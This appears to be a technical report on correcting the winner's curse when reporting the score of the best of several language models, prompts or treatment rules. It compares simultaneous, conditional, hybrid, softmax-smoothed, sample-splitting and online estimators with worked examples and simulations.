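With two candidates, the hybrid is of little use to a developer who wants a lower bound. It is 2.2 points below the simultaneous bound at the near-tie, and at best about half a point above it. With ten independent candidates, the simultaneous bound is 66.7% whatever the lead, while the hybrid ranges from 64.9% at a near-tie to 68.5% for a clear winner. The hybrid becomes the better bound at a lead of 2.7 points, but the average lead among ten equally good candidates is only 1.1 points.

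A simpler alternative splits the allowed error probability between a simultaneous bound and a conditional bound, then reports the higher of the two. Sood shows that the hybrid always beats this alternative, though not by much.

Two applications by Andrews and colleagues show how much these corrections depend on the winner's lead. In JOBSTART, a trial of job training at 13 sites, one site raised earnings by more than $6,500 and the others had little effect. The conditional and hybrid corrections changed that site's estimate by at most $3, and their intervals were within about 4% of the conventional length, while the simultaneous interval was 47% longer. The second application selected neighbourhoods in 50 US regions by estimated economic mobility, and many of the candidates had similar estimates. The average interval width was 1.13 percentile points for the conventional method, 3.58 for the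 hybrid and 21.46 for the conditional method.

Public leaderboards can resemble the second case. The top two entries on SWE-bench Verified are tied at 79.2%, so under the normal model the conditional lower bound for each is minus infinity. The hybrid lower bound is about 71.6% when it allows for all 173 entries without using their correlations, and the simultaneous bound on the same basis is 72.9%.

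### Narrowing the list without conditioning

Unlike the conditional bound, Zrnic and Fithian's two methods, locally simultaneous inference and the zoom correction, need not be wider than the ordinary simultaneous interval when the candidates are close. But their correction shrinks more slowly as the winner's lead grows. With two independent candidates and a standard error of 2.05 points, both methods keep the full correction at the lower end of a two-sided 90% interval until the lead reaches about 16 points, while the conditional bound is within 0.2 points of the naive one at a lead of 6.

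In simulations by Zrnic and Fithian, the hybrid and the zoom correction gave intervals of similar width, but the hybrid became more conservative as the number of candidates grew. Its first step corrects for every candidate, including those with no chance of winning. Zrnic and Fithian propose using the zoom correction for that step, and expect the combination to outperform the ordinary hybrid.

They also applied their methods to AI leaderboards, but left out conditional and hybrid inference because the dependence between the models' scores was hard to characterise. This is mainly a problem for outsiders, since a developer who has every candidate's item-level scores can estimate the correlations directly. On Chatbot Arena, the 90% confidence set for the model with the highest true win rate contained six models with the zoom correction and nine with a Bonferroni correction for every model. When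 models were ranked by Bradley-Terry score, which estimates a model's strength from its wins and losses, the zoom set contained one model and the Bonferroni set contained two.

### A guarantee for a named model

A bound with an average guarantee covers the winner's true score in 95% of all samples, but its errors can be concentrated in the samples where one candidate wins. Suppose two independent candidates differ in true score by two standard errors. The simultaneous bound covers the winner's true score about 96% of the time overall. The worse candidate wins only 8% of the time, but the bound is above its true score in 20% of those wins. The conditional bound is wrong in 5% of each candidate's wins.

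The difference matters when readers see only some of the wins. If a company publishes a comparison only when its new model comes first, and that model is the worse of these two, one in five of the published simultaneous bounds will be too high. A buyer who can deploy only open-weight models might read leaderboards only when one ranks first. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, name leaderboards as an application and draw the same distinction for drugs. A claim made about drug A because it won a trial needs a conditional guarantee, but a claim about the winning drug, whichever it is, may need only an average one.

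In one of their simulations, the zoom correction had the right coverage on average but not conditional on which candidate won. Conditional intervals of the kind described here were about six times as long as those from their own method, which keeps the conditional guarantee by adding randomness to the choice of winner.

Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid by default, and conditional inference only where a specific concern about selection calls for it. The hybrid has only the average guarantee. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the corrections to models ranked below first place.

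A guarantee can also be "conditional" in a weaker sense. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for automatic prompt search is conditional on a finished search and its shortlist, but not on which prompt won.

### The rule behind the cut-off

The cut-off comes from the selection rule, so the developer must know that rule exactly. Suppose a new prompt scores 72.0% and the default 70.0%, with independent errors. If the developer keeps the higher score, the cut-off is 70.0% and the conditional bound is 65.3%. But if the developer would have switched prompts only for a gain of at least 1.5 points, the cut-off is 71.5% and the correct bound from the same data is 46.7%. A rule such as "the cheapest model within a point of the best" needs its own cut-off, and an informal decision in a meeting may not have one that anyone can write down. When Xu and colleagues contrast this approach with their bootstrap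 correction, they mention that each rule needs a separate derivation.

An undisclosed candidate causes the same problem. If the provider of the 72.0% model also tested a variant that scored 71.9%, that variant may set the cut-off, which would make a bound computed from the published runner-up too high. Yang and Chen therefore limit their claims about leaderboards with hidden variants to average guarantees, because a conditional guarantee would require the private scores. A simultaneous bound, which holds for any selection rule, is also much less sensitive to one missing variant.

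### Testing an update to the winner

*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives a conditional guarantee for language models that does not collapse at near-ties, but it addresses a different question. A developer picks the best of several checkpoints on a set of items, trains it further, and wants to know whether the update improved it. Reusing the items saves money because the old checkpoint's marks already exist. With 256 new evaluations, the developer can compare the two versions on 256 reused items but only 128 fresh ones, since both versions must be evaluated on fresh items. Selection probably makes the old checkpoint's marks too high, which makes the update look worse and a false claim of improvement less likely.

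The test counts the items that the update repairs and the items it breaks. If the update makes no difference on average, repairs and breaks are equally likely, so the p-value is the chance of getting at least as many heads as there were repairs when a fair coin is tossed once for each changed item. With 49 repairs and 31 breaks, the p-value is about 0.03, and the update passes at the 5% level. It would fail with 45 repairs and 35 breaks, which give a p-value of 0.16.

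Chen and Li prove that, whichever checkpoint won, an update that brings no real gain passes at most 5% of the time. The proof allows any dependence between candidates on the same item and does not use a normal approximation. If a break (an item only the old checkpoint got right) were instead a repair (an item only the updated one got right), with everything else fixed, the old checkpoint would have a lower score and be less likely to have won. Conditioning on its win therefore makes results that would pass the update less likely. The theorem requires right-or-wrong marks, selection by highest score with a fixed rule for ties, and a training recipe for the update that the developer fixed without using these items.

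They tested a version that combines reused and fresh items on 112 groups of models, some with helpful updates and some with harmful ones. On a word-inflection task, it raised average accuracy by 1.9 percentage points compared with accepting every update and by 4.5 compared with accepting none. On classifying bank customers' requests, the gains were 16.8 and 5.4 points. The experiments did not show higher accuracy than a test on fresh items alone with the same budget. The test also gives no lower bound on the updated model's score, because it concerns only the change from the old checkpoint.

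## Replacing the hard choice with a smooth one

The winner's score is hard to analyse because it is a maximum, which has a kink where two candidates tie. Thresholding alters the maximum but adds cut-offs. Smoothing replaces the winner's score with a weighted average of all the candidates' scores, with weights that rise gradually with the score. This average has no kink, so normal theory applies to it, but it estimates something other than the score of the model the developer keeps.

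### Weights instead of a winner

The usual weights are called softmax weights. A candidate with observed score μ̂ⱼ receives

wⱼ = exp(μ̂ⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(μ̂ₖ/τ),

where the sum runs over all K candidates. The temperature τ is in the same units as the scores. As τ approaches zero, the winner takes all the weight, and as τ grows, the weights become equal. The table shows the result for the two checkpoints that scored 72.0% and 70.0% on 500 items.

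| Temperature (points) | Weight on the leader | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 71.8% |
| 10 | 0.550 | 71.1% |
| 100 | 0.505 | 71.0% |

A short calculation limits how far the weighted average can fall below the maximum. Let H = −Σ wⱼ log wⱼ be the entropy of the weights, which is zero when one candidate has all the weight and log K when the weights are equal. Substituting the formula for the weights gives

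weighted average + τH = τ × log Σ exp(μ̂ⱼ/τ).

The right-hand side is called the log-sum-exp. It is at least as large as the highest score, because the sum includes that score's own term. Therefore

maximum − weighted average ≤ τH ≤ τ log K.

For ten candidates and a temperature of one point, the shortfall is at most 2.3 points, and it is usually smaller. It is zero when all the candidates tie, since averaging equal scores changes nothing, and close to zero when the winner is far ahead. For two candidates whose scores differ by d, the shortfall is d/(1 + exp(d/τ)), which peaks at 0.28τ when d is 1.28τ. If nine candidates all trail the leader by 2.1τ, the shortfall is 1.10τ.

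### Smoothness against accuracy

Normal theory approximates the function by its tangent, so it is accurate only if the function is nearly straight across the range of the noise. The softmax average bends over a range of about τ, so τ must be well above s, the standard error of the observed gap between two candidates. At a tie, the remaining upward bias is then about s²/(4τ), which shrinks as τ grows. But the largest shortfall, 0.28τ, grows with τ and soon exceeds the standard error of the score. A τ well below s makes the shortfall small but restores the kink. Adding items lowers s but doesn't resolve the conflict, because τ would still have to be both much larger and much smaller than s.

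The next table shows this trade-off for the two checkpoints, where s is 1.79 points. It gives the weighted average's mean error, in percentage points, as an estimate of the winner's own true score, under the same normal model as the comparison of thresholding methods.

| True gap (standard errors) | True gap (points) | τ = 1.8 points | τ = 3.6 points | τ = 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.37 | +0.21 | +0.01 |
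| 1 | 1.8 | +0.06 | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| 2 | 3.6 | −0.27 | −0.75 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 5.4 | −0.26 | −0.90 | −2.59 |
| 4 | 7.1 | −0.15 | −0.82 | −3.44 |

Without smoothing, the error at a tie is +0.71 points. Setting the softmax temperature τ equal to the noise halves that error and does little harm elsewhere, but the m-out-of-n bootstrap correction of Xu and colleagues leaves a smaller error at ties and does less harm elsewhere. One reason is that selection bias comes mostly from candidates whose observed scores are nearly equal, while the softmax average subtracts nothing when the observed scores are equal and most when they differ by 1.28τ.

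### The log-sum-exp version

In their comment on the paper by Laber and colleagues, Goldberg and colleagues proposed a smooth form of two-stage Q-learning. They call it SoftMax, but it uses the log-sum-exp and not the weighted average. The pseudo-outcome becomes

m̂₂(H₂) + (1/α) × log(1 + exp(α × ĉ₂(H₂))),

where α is one over the temperature. Ordinary Q-learning is the limit as α goes to infinity.

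The log-sum-exp is always above the maximum. With two treatments, the gap is largest at a tie, where it equals log(2)/α. The maximum of the estimates is already too high on average, so this smoothing can only increase the bias of a level, such as a benchmark score. It could still improve a comparison between first-stage treatments if the added amounts cancelled. Goldberg and colleagues simulated two-arm trials with 10 patients and values of α between 1 and 6, and found that the bias fell as α rose and the smoothing weakened. They also found no large bias away from a tie, unlike with soft thresholding.

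According to the paper's first theorem, if α grows faster than √n, the first-stage error has a limiting distribution with mean zero, even when some patients are tied. This cannot hold in general, because at that rate the smoothed and ordinary maxima differ by less than the sampling noise, so the smoothed estimate must have the same limiting bias as ordinary Q-learning. The proof approximates the curve by its tangent at the true contrast, which fails when the curve bends within the range of the noise. The paper's bound on the bias under local alternatives relies on the same approximation.

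Their advice on inference does not depend on that theorem. If α is fixed, standard intervals are valid for the smoothed quantity, but the gap between that quantity and the real target never disappears. If α grows, they consider the problem non-regular again and recommend adaptive intervals like those of Laber and colleagues.

Goldberg and colleagues also suggest changing the target to a truncated value, which counts only patients whose expected treatment effect exceeds a small threshold ε at both stages. They argue that this value is regular because it excludes the patients with near-zero effects, who cause the nonregularity. The truncated value has no useful counterpart on a benchmark, because it would exclude every item if the contrast between two candidates were below ε.

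### Why averaging over patients helps

*Inference on Optimal Dynamic Policies via Softmax Approximation* uses the weighted average, which has no error at an exact tie. It proves that ordinary confidence intervals can then cover the unsmoothed value of the best two-stage regime, even if treatments are tied for many patients.

The proof needs a condition on patients for whom two treatments are nearly tied. Write β for 1/τ, and let Δ be the amount by which a treatment falls short of the best one for a given patient. A patient with Δ = 0 contributes no smoothing error. For other patients, the error is at most about Δ × exp(−βΔ), which never exceeds a constant multiple of 1/β and is negligible once Δ exceeds a few multiples of 1/β. If the density of Δ just above zero is bounded, the share of patients with a nonzero Δ that small is at most proportional to 1/β, so the average error over all patients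 is at most of order 1/β².

For valid inference, this error must shrink faster than 1/√n, so β must grow faster than n^(1/4). β must also grow more slowly than n^(1/2), so that the curve stays nearly straight over the range of the noise. More generally, the density near zero can be as large as a constant times Δ^(δ − 1), with δ between 0 and 1, and β must then grow faster than n^(1/(2(1 + δ))).

The simulations vary the treatment effect sizes in the two periods, with 100 data sets per setting. The table gives the range of coverage of 90% intervals for the optimal value across four settings.

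| β | Coverage, n = 1,000 | Coverage, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| n^0.15 (too slow) | 68–87% | 72–89% |
| n^0.26 (within the range) | 81–88% | 86–89% |
| n^0.75 (too fast) | 69–83% | 77–90% |

Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, but both kinds of failure appear where the theory predicts. The fast rate did worst when neither treatment had any effect, so that every choice was a tie. The slow rate did worst when the first treatment helped every patient equally and the second did nothing. The gap between treatments is then the same for every patient, as on a benchmark, so the smoothing error does not average out.

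Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the method in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*. They drop the assumption that treatment effects follow a linear model and cover other averages of a maximum. Their method fits a fixed number of regression models, whereas two earlier general approaches refit theirs more times as the sample grows. If no patient is tied, the estimate is as precise as any regular estimate can be. They too assume a bounded density of near-ties. Without it, they note, the worst-case smoothing error is of order 1/β, and making that error negligible would require the regression estimates to converge faster than is generally possible.

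For two candidates on a benchmark, the density condition holds at any fixed pair of true scores, because the gap is either zero or a positive constant. In both cases, the softmax average is normal in the limit around the best candidate's true score. But this guarantee is only pointwise, like that of penalised Q-learning, and it fails near a tie in the same way. When the true gap is h/√n and β grows more slowly than √n, the weights each approach one half, so the estimate is again close to the plain average of the two scores.

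Real benchmarks are small enough that the problem also occurs when one model is clearly better. With scores between 0 and 1 and 500 items, β = n^0.26 is about 5, so the temperature, 1/β, is about 20 percentage points. Suppose two candidates with independent errors have true scores of 75% and 65%. The softmax average of their true scores is 71.2%, and the 95% interval contains the better candidate's true score only about a third of the time. The naive interval would work well here, since the worse candidate almost never wins. The theory restricts only how fast β grows with n, so a developer could multiply β by a constant, but it does not determine which constant suits 500 items.

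### SIREN: weights from one half, scores from the other

SIREN, by Zhang and colleagues, applies softmax weights to language-model evaluation. After an automatic search has tried many prompts on a set of development items, the developer takes these steps:

1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts that the search retained, and score all of them on a separate pool of items.
2. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
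3. Compute softmax weights from the scores on the scoring half.
4. Apply those weights to the prompts' scores on the held-out half.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten splits and average the results.

The interval comes from a bootstrap that does not rerun these steps. It first calculates each item's contribution ψ̂ᵢ to the estimate. The contribution has two parts, since an item's marks affect the held-out scores directly in some splits and affect the weights in others. The derivative of the softmax function measures the effect on the weights. The bootstrap then draws a standard normal number ζᵢ for each of the M items and computes

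(1/M) × Σ ζᵢ × (ψ̂ᵢ − average ψ̂).

Two thousand draws of this sum approximate the distribution of the estimate's error. Using the same ζᵢ for an item across every model and search budget preserves the correlation between their scores, so the method can also give simultaneous bands and intervals for comparisons fixed in advance.

Two theorems support the interval. The first shows that the estimate's error is approximately an average of independent item contributions, and so has a normal limit. The second shows that the bootstrap reproduces this limit, provided the calculated contributions are close to the true ones on average. Both assume that the items are independent and that the shortlist and the number of splits are fixed. They also require a smooth weighting rule with bounded derivatives. Weighting with a fixed temperature meets this requirement, but choosing the highest score outright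 does not, unless an extra condition keeps the candidates' scores apart.

### The simulations at a temperature of 0.1

Zhang and colleagues tested the interval on simulated right-or-wrong marks, with a temperature of 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The nominal 95% interval had coverage between 93.9% and 95.9% for pools of 100 to 2,000 items and shortlists of 2 to 10 prompts. Resampling the items and rerunning the whole procedure gave intervals of nearly the same width but took about 38 times as long. Going from one split to five narrowed the interval by 22%, and going from five to ten narrowed it by another 4%.

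In a comparison using 500 items and two prompts, with each method judged against its own target, coverage with a hard choice of the best prompt in each split fell to 89.8% when the prompts differed by about 3.7 points of accuracy. Coverage with softmax weights stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% at every gap. The bootstrap fails for the hard choice because a small change in an item's marks usually leaves the winner unchanged, so the derivative of the choice is zero. The bootstrap therefore misses the variation that arises when different samples produce different winners, and underestimates the standard deviation by up to 15%. Switching to softmax weights whenever the winner changed often between splits raised the worst coverage only to 92.8%.

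In a third simulation, all the prompts were equally good. The naive 95% interval covered the true score 95.7% of the time with one prompt and 49.3% of the time with 50. With 50 prompts, every naive interval that missed was entirely above the true score, while SIREN's interval covered the true score 94.4% of the time. This is the most favourable case for SIREN, because any weighted average of equal true scores equals the winner's true score.

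### A temperature of 1 gives nearly the average

The experiments on real models used a temperature of 1, with scores between 0 and 1. Two prompts scoring 0.72 and 0.70 receive weights of 0.505 and 0.495. A prompt that answered everything correctly would receive only e (about 2.72) times the weight of one that got everything wrong. On a shortlist of ten, the best prompt gets at most about 23% of the weight. The reported figure is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist.

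Zhang and colleagues describe the weighted average as the expected score when the prompt to deploy is picked at random, with the weights as probabilities. At this temperature, the weights hardly respond to the scores, so the interval differs little from an ordinary one for the shortlist's average. Accounting for uncertainty in the weights matters more at a temperature of 0.1, where ignoring it lowered coverage to 91.7% in one setting.

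In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues tuned eleven open-weight models using maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They used two search methods and four budgets, which makes 176 combinations across the two subjects. The next table gives the average absolute error, in percentage points, for four ways of reporting the result, first against SIREN's softmax target and then against a target that matches each method's own rule.

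| Reported score | Error against the softmax target | Error against its own target |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the full pool | 1.85 | 0.22 |
| Winner of one half, scored on the other | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | 1.30 | 0.56 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 |

SIREN's large advantage in the middle column disappears when each method is compared with its own target. Both targets come from the same table of marks as the reported scores, so they treat the observed items as the whole population. The highest score in that population is by definition the best prompt's true score, so neither column measures the winner's curse on fresh questions. The 0.22 points in the last column are the average regret from choosing a prompt on resampled items, not the overstatement caused by luck.

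Some of the differences between the best prompt's score and the softmax target are too large to be luck. For Qwen2.5-7B on maths, with random search and the smallest budget, the best prompt scored 32.4% and the softmax target was 21.3%. With 1,251 items, picking the best of ten equally good prompts with independent errors would add only about 2 points. Most of the 11-point difference must come from weak prompts that stayed on the shortlist but that no developer would deploy.

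The choice of target can even change whether tuning appears to help. In the same experiment, Phi-3.5 scored 19.2% with its default prompt and 23.4% with its best tuned prompt. Choosing the prompt on one half of the pool and scoring it on the other gave 23.5% on average, so the gain is probably real. SIREN's estimate was 17.4%, below the default. The softmax target is also below the default, so the comparison counts SIREN's result that tuning hurt as correct and the held-out result that it helped as wrong.

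### The prompt the search returned

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their softmax rule may have a different expected score from the prompt a search returns, and they tested the difference directly. They drew five development samples of 100 law questions and ran a random search for Qwen3-8B twice on each. Each search chose from 18 configurations. SIREN used a separate pool of 200 questions, and another 200 served as an audit.

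On the audit questions, the softmax rule averaged 34.4%, 0.8 points below the returned prompts' 35.2%. For one run fixed in advance, SIREN's estimate was 34.96%, close to the 34.73% that the run's softmax rule scored in the audit. That score was 0.47 points below the average returned prompt, with a 95% interval for the difference from −2.98 to 1.89. The interval was too wide to establish equivalence within the one-point margin that Zhang and colleagues had set. Running two more searches per development sample changed the difference to −0.34 points but barely narrowed the interval. The difference was similar in a five-fold cross-validation on 1,101 law questions, where the softmax rule scored 0.35 points below the returned prompts.

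These differences are small, but they come from one model on one subject. The maths examples show that the gap can be many times larger when a shortlist contains poor prompts.

SIREN's interval is valid for the softmax rule on a frozen shortlist if the pool's items are independent and were not used in the search. It suits a developer who assigns prompts at random or wants to know how good the shortlist is as a whole. Its lower end is also a safe lower bound on the best prompt's true score, since a weighted average of true scores cannot exceed the highest one.

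The lower end gives a weaker guarantee for the prompt that scores highest on the pool. With two equally noisy prompts and nearly equal weights, a 95% lower bound on their average is at or below the winner's true score at least about 95% of the time under the normal model. With ten prompts, this coverage can drop to about 93%, for example when five have a true score of 70.8% and five 69.2%, with independent errors on 500 items, because a prompt from the weaker group sometimes wins. When one prompt is far better than the rest, the bound holds but may be many points too low. If the search picked its prompt without using the pool, the developer can avoid both problems by scoring that prompt alone on the pool and reporting its ordinary interval.

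## Choosing on some items and scoring on others

A developer who has only one benchmark can choose a candidate on some of the items and score it on the rest. This makes the ordinary interval valid again, but each item can then be used only for choosing or only for scoring.

### One half to choose, the other to score

Suppose the developer splits 500 items at random into two halves, keeps the candidate with the highest score on the first half, and reports its score on the second. Given the results on the first half, the candidate is fixed, and its score on the second half is an average of 250 independent marks centred on its true score. The naive interval therefore has its usual coverage, whether the first half produced a clear win, a near-tie or a tie.

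The guarantee holds regardless of the number of candidates, their correlation, or the rule for choosing among them. It also holds separately for each candidate that might win, unlike the guarantee from the simultaneous bound. However, the developer has to keep the chosen candidate even if its score on the second half is disappointing, because picking another would be a new selection. Questions that share a reading passage should go into the same half. Otherwise, a candidate that does well on a passage by luck will have an advantage in both the choice and the score.

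Scoring on 250 items instead of 500 raises the standard error from 2.05 to 2.90 points for a true score near 70%, which puts the 95% lower bound 4.8 points below the score instead of 3.4. Choosing on 250 items is also less reliable. If two candidates' true scores differ by one point and their errors have correlation 0.8, the better one wins 78% of the time on 500 items and 71% on 250.

Letting the parts overlap would save only a small number of items. Wang (2023), in *Inference for Dynamic Treatment Regimes Using Overlap Sampling Splitting*, requires the overlap's share of the data to shrink toward zero as the sample grows, and uses an overlap of √n observations in simulations, which would be 22 items here. Wang's interval for the difference in value between the chosen regime and the best one was too conservative to be very useful.

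### Against the simultaneous bound

The next table compares the split with the simultaneous bound in two extreme cases, one where all candidates are equally good and one where a single candidate is far ahead. It shows how many percentage points, on average, the 95% lower bound falls below the true score of the candidate kept, so smaller numbers are better.

| Candidates | Split in half, either case | Simultaneous, all tied, ρ = 0 | Simultaneous, all tied, ρ = 0.8 | Simultaneous, clear winner, ρ = 0 | Simultaneous, clear winner, ρ = 0.8 |
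|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 5.4 |

When the candidates are tied, the simultaneous bound is better than splitting for any number of them, because selection has already raised the winner's score. Splitting gives a better bound only when one candidate is clearly ahead and there are more than about five independent candidates, or about 17 at ρ = 0.8. Even then, a developer who has all the marks can do better with the conditional bound, which approaches the naive margin of 3.4 points as the lead grows. Splitting is easier to justify when the developer cannot list every candidate or has no marks for some of them.

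Using more items for scoring than for choosing narrows the margin. With 100 items for choosing and 400 for scoring, it falls from 4.8 to 3.8 points. The drawback is that 100 items often put candidates in the wrong order when they are a point or two apart. A clear winner will still come first, and the choice makes no difference among equally good candidates.

### Why swapping the halves does not repair the loss

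The developer can choose on the first half and score on the second, then swap the halves and average the two scores. If the same candidate is chosen both times, the average is its score on all 500 items, and the standard error appears to return to 2.05 points.

When candidates are nearly tied, however, the two halves may choose different ones. In the example of two checkpoints with 360 and 350 correct answers, this happens in about a quarter of random splits. Luedtke and van der Laan warn that the usual intervals for the averaged estimate then fail. At a tie, the choice never settles on one candidate, however large the sample, and each half is used both to choose and to score, so the two results depend on each other in a complicated way. Shi, Lu and Song (2020), in *Breaking the Curse of Nonregularity with Subagging*, add that the two estimates can be correlated, which makes the variance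 of their average hard to estimate.

For two candidates the dependence is easy to see. Let D₁ and D₂ be the gaps between their scores on the two halves. The swapped estimate equals

average of the two candidates' full scores ± (|D₁| + |D₂|)/4,

with a plus sign if the same candidate wins both halves and a minus sign if the winners differ. If the gaps are 3 points and 1 point, the estimate is therefore one point above the average or one point below it. Agreement between the halves raises both results and disagreement lowers both, so their errors don't cancel as independent errors would.

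When the candidates' true scores are equal, the estimate is unbiased, but its variance is 1 + (1 − ρ)/π times that of a single candidate's full score. With independent errors, the true standard error is 15% larger than the usual formula gives, and we calculate that the nominal 95% interval covers the true score about 92% of the time. At ρ = 0.8, the standard error is only 3% larger and coverage is about 94%, so the interval is only slightly too narrow for neighbouring checkpoints. The extra variance disappears when one candidate is far ahead. The right correction therefore depends on the true gap relative to the noise, which we cannot determine from the data.

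The average also estimates the wrong quantity for many developers. When the two halves lead to different choices, the average is centred between the true scores of two candidates, but the developer will release only one of them.

Taking more splits doesn't automatically help. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) proves a central limit theorem for averages over repeated splits, but warns that in some important cases, confidence intervals based on the normal approximation can contain the true value less often than they should. For comparing two models, it proposes an interval that accounts for the dependence between splits.

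Shi and colleagues get a normal limit by choosing on a small random subsample, scoring on everything else, and averaging over many subsamples. If the subsample's share of the data shrinks to zero as n grows, as it does with n/log n observations, the averaged choice converges to a fixed mixture even when the options are tied. SIREN's softmax weights, averaged over ten splits, have a similar effect.

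On a benchmark of 500 items, n/log n is 80, and each candidate's weight in the final figure is roughly the share of 80-item subsamples on which it scores highest. For tied options, Shi and colleagues prove that their interval is asymptotically narrower than the one an analyst would get by knowing a best rule in advance, because averaging equally good options removes noise. But if two checkpoints are 2 points apart with ρ = 0.8, the better one scores higher on only 73% of the subsamples, and the estimate falls on average 0.5 points below the better one's true score. As with penalised Q-learning, the guarantee covers fixed gaps and exact ties but not a gap of h/√n.

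### Choosing on the past and scoring on what comes next

Luedtke and van der Laan avoid the circular dependence by ordering the data. Their online one-step estimator always chooses on earlier observations and scores on later ones. For a list of candidates and 500 items, it works as follows.

1. Put the items in random order.
2. Find the candidate with the highest score on the first 50 items, and record its marks on items 51 to 100.
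3. Find the leader on the first 100 items, which may be a different candidate, and record its marks on items 101 to 150.
4. Continue in this way until the leader on the first 450 items supplies the marks for the last 50.
5. Average the 450 recorded marks, giving each a weight of 1/σ̂, where σ̂ is the standard deviation of that candidate's marks on the earlier items.

The standard error is σ̄/√450, where σ̄ is one over the average weight. For scores near 70%, this is 2.16 points, compared with 2.90 when the items are split in half, because every item after the first 50 is used for scoring. The chunks after the first can be as small as one item. The weights hardly matter when items are marked right or wrong, since σ̂ is about 0.458 for a candidate at 70% and 0.449 for one at 72%. They matter more for graded marks, where equally good candidates can have very different spreads.

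The normal limit holds because the developer chooses each candidate before recording its mark, using only earlier marks. Given everything that came before, the mark's expected error is therefore zero. A running total of such errors is called a martingale. Its increments are uncorrelated even though each choice depends on all the earlier marks, and dividing by σ̂ gives each increment a variance of about one. The total is then approximately normal by a central limit theorem for martingales. The theorem does not require the choice to settle on one candidate, so the leader can keep changing forever, as it does when candidates are tied.

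The estimate is centred on the weighted average true score of the successive leaders. The lower bound is therefore valid for the best candidate's true score at any gap, but the upper bound can fail at a gap of h/√n. Luedtke and van der Laan also prove that the interval covers the value of the rule learned from all the data, provided that this value and the average value of the earlier rules approach the same number faster than 1/√n. This condition also fails at a gap of h/√n.

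We checked the near-tie case for two candidates with independent errors, scoring item by item on a very large benchmark. The 95% lower bound covers the overall winner's true score about 95% of the time when the true gap is zero, one or two standard errors of a single score. As with the simultaneous bound, the miss rate depends on which candidate wins. At a gap of two standard errors, the bound is too high in about 14% of the cases where the worse candidate wins. Nobody appears to have shown that overall coverage stays at 95% with more than two candidates.

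### Half a mark for every broken tie

With two candidates and right-or-wrong marks, the online estimate has a simple form. Let the developer update the choice after every item, starting from the first, and take the average of the two marks whenever the running totals are level. The recorded total then equals

winner's total − ½ × number of times a disputed item breaks a tie in the running totals,

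where a disputed item is one that only one of the candidates answers correctly. The reason is that the recorded marks follow the leader's total exactly while someone leads. When the totals are level and one candidate moves ahead, the leader's total gains a full mark, but the record gains only half.

A candidate that is much better than the others takes the lead early and keeps it, so it loses only half a mark or slightly more. Equally good candidates keep tying, and the deductions add up, on average, to exactly the selection bias. The correction therefore depends on how the lead developed, which can't be worked out from the final scores.

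It also makes the result depend on the order of the items. For the checkpoints with 360 and 350 correct answers, we calculate an average deduction of 2.8 marks over all orders, which lowers the winner's score from 72.0% to 71.4%. In about 95% of orders, the estimate lies between 70.6% and 71.9%. The lower bound averages about 68.1%, almost the same as the simultaneous bound of 68.2%, which does not depend on the order.

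A developer should therefore fix the random order before looking at any results, since picking the order that gives the best result would be another selection. The benchmark's own order is a poor substitute because, if the questions are sorted by subject, the method could choose a candidate on mathematics and score it on law. Averaging the estimate over many orders would remove its dependence on one arbitrary order, but Luedtke and van der Laan note that the usual justification for such averaging does not apply here, and they leave the question open.

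The next table compares the methods for ten candidates whose true scores vary around 70% with a standard deviation of one point. It assumes normal errors with ρ = 0.8.

| Method on 500 items | Average true score of the kept candidate | Average 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 250 to choose, 250 to score | 70.9% | 66.2% |
| 100 to choose, 400 to score | 70.7% | 66.9% |
| Online, starting after 50 items | 71.1% | 67.3% |
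| Simultaneous bound | 71.1% | 67.5% |

The online method recovers most of the tightness lost by splitting the items. Its lower bound becomes tighter than the simultaneous bound when one candidate is far ahead, falling 3.6 points below the true score compared with 4.6 for the simultaneous bound.

### What the simulated trials found

Luedtke and van der Laan tested the method in four kinds of simulated trial, with 2,000 runs per setting and 250 to 4,000 patients. In three of the four, the treatment had no effect on a substantial share of patients, or the second of two treatments had no effect on anyone. The online method's two-sided 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage in all four, and its lower bounds had coverage above 95%. A standard estimator that learned and evaluated the rule on the same patients came close to 95% only in the fourth, and its lower bounds still had too little coverage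 there.

They also compared it with the m-out-of-n bootstrap in trials of 1,000 patients. With full-size resamples, the bootstrap's coverage was 77% and 65% in the two trials with ties. Where a smaller m brought coverage close to 95%, the bootstrap intervals were 1.5 to 2 times as wide as the online ones, even with the best fixed m for each setting. The order of the patients made some difference to the online intervals. When they analysed the same data in two orders in one of the trials with ties, one interval covered the truth and the other missed it in 6% to 7% of runs.

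Longer lists of candidates are harder because the early choices rest on very few observations. In their paper on the largest of many parameters, Luedtke and van der Laan looked for the strongest correlation between an outcome and any of many predictors. With 200 predictors and 200 observations, or 2,000 predictors and 500 observations, a simple Bonferroni correction detected real correlations slightly more often than the online method when the noise varied between observations. With 30,000 predictors and 2,000 observations, the online method did better when the predictors were correlated with one another. The second case is closer to a set of similar checkpoints, but few developers have thousands of candidates.

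### Cross-validation and the quantity it covers

Cross-validation extends the swap from two halves to several folds, and it can look much safer than the theory suggests. In *Performance and Application of Estimators for the Value of an Optimal Dynamic Treatment Rule*, Montoya, Skeem and colleagues (2021) simulated 1,000 trials of 1,000 patients each. One estimator learned a treatment rule and evaluated it on the same patients. A cross-validated version learned a rule on all folds but one, evaluated it on the fold left out, and averaged the results over the folds.

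With the most flexible learning methods, including random forests, reusing the data overstated the learned rule's value by 12.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval contained the true value only 22.5% of the time. Cross-validation reduced the bias to 0.13 points and raised coverage to 93.9%. The 12.7-point bias is far larger than any selection bias in this report's ten-candidate examples because a flexible learner in effect searches a huge number of rules.

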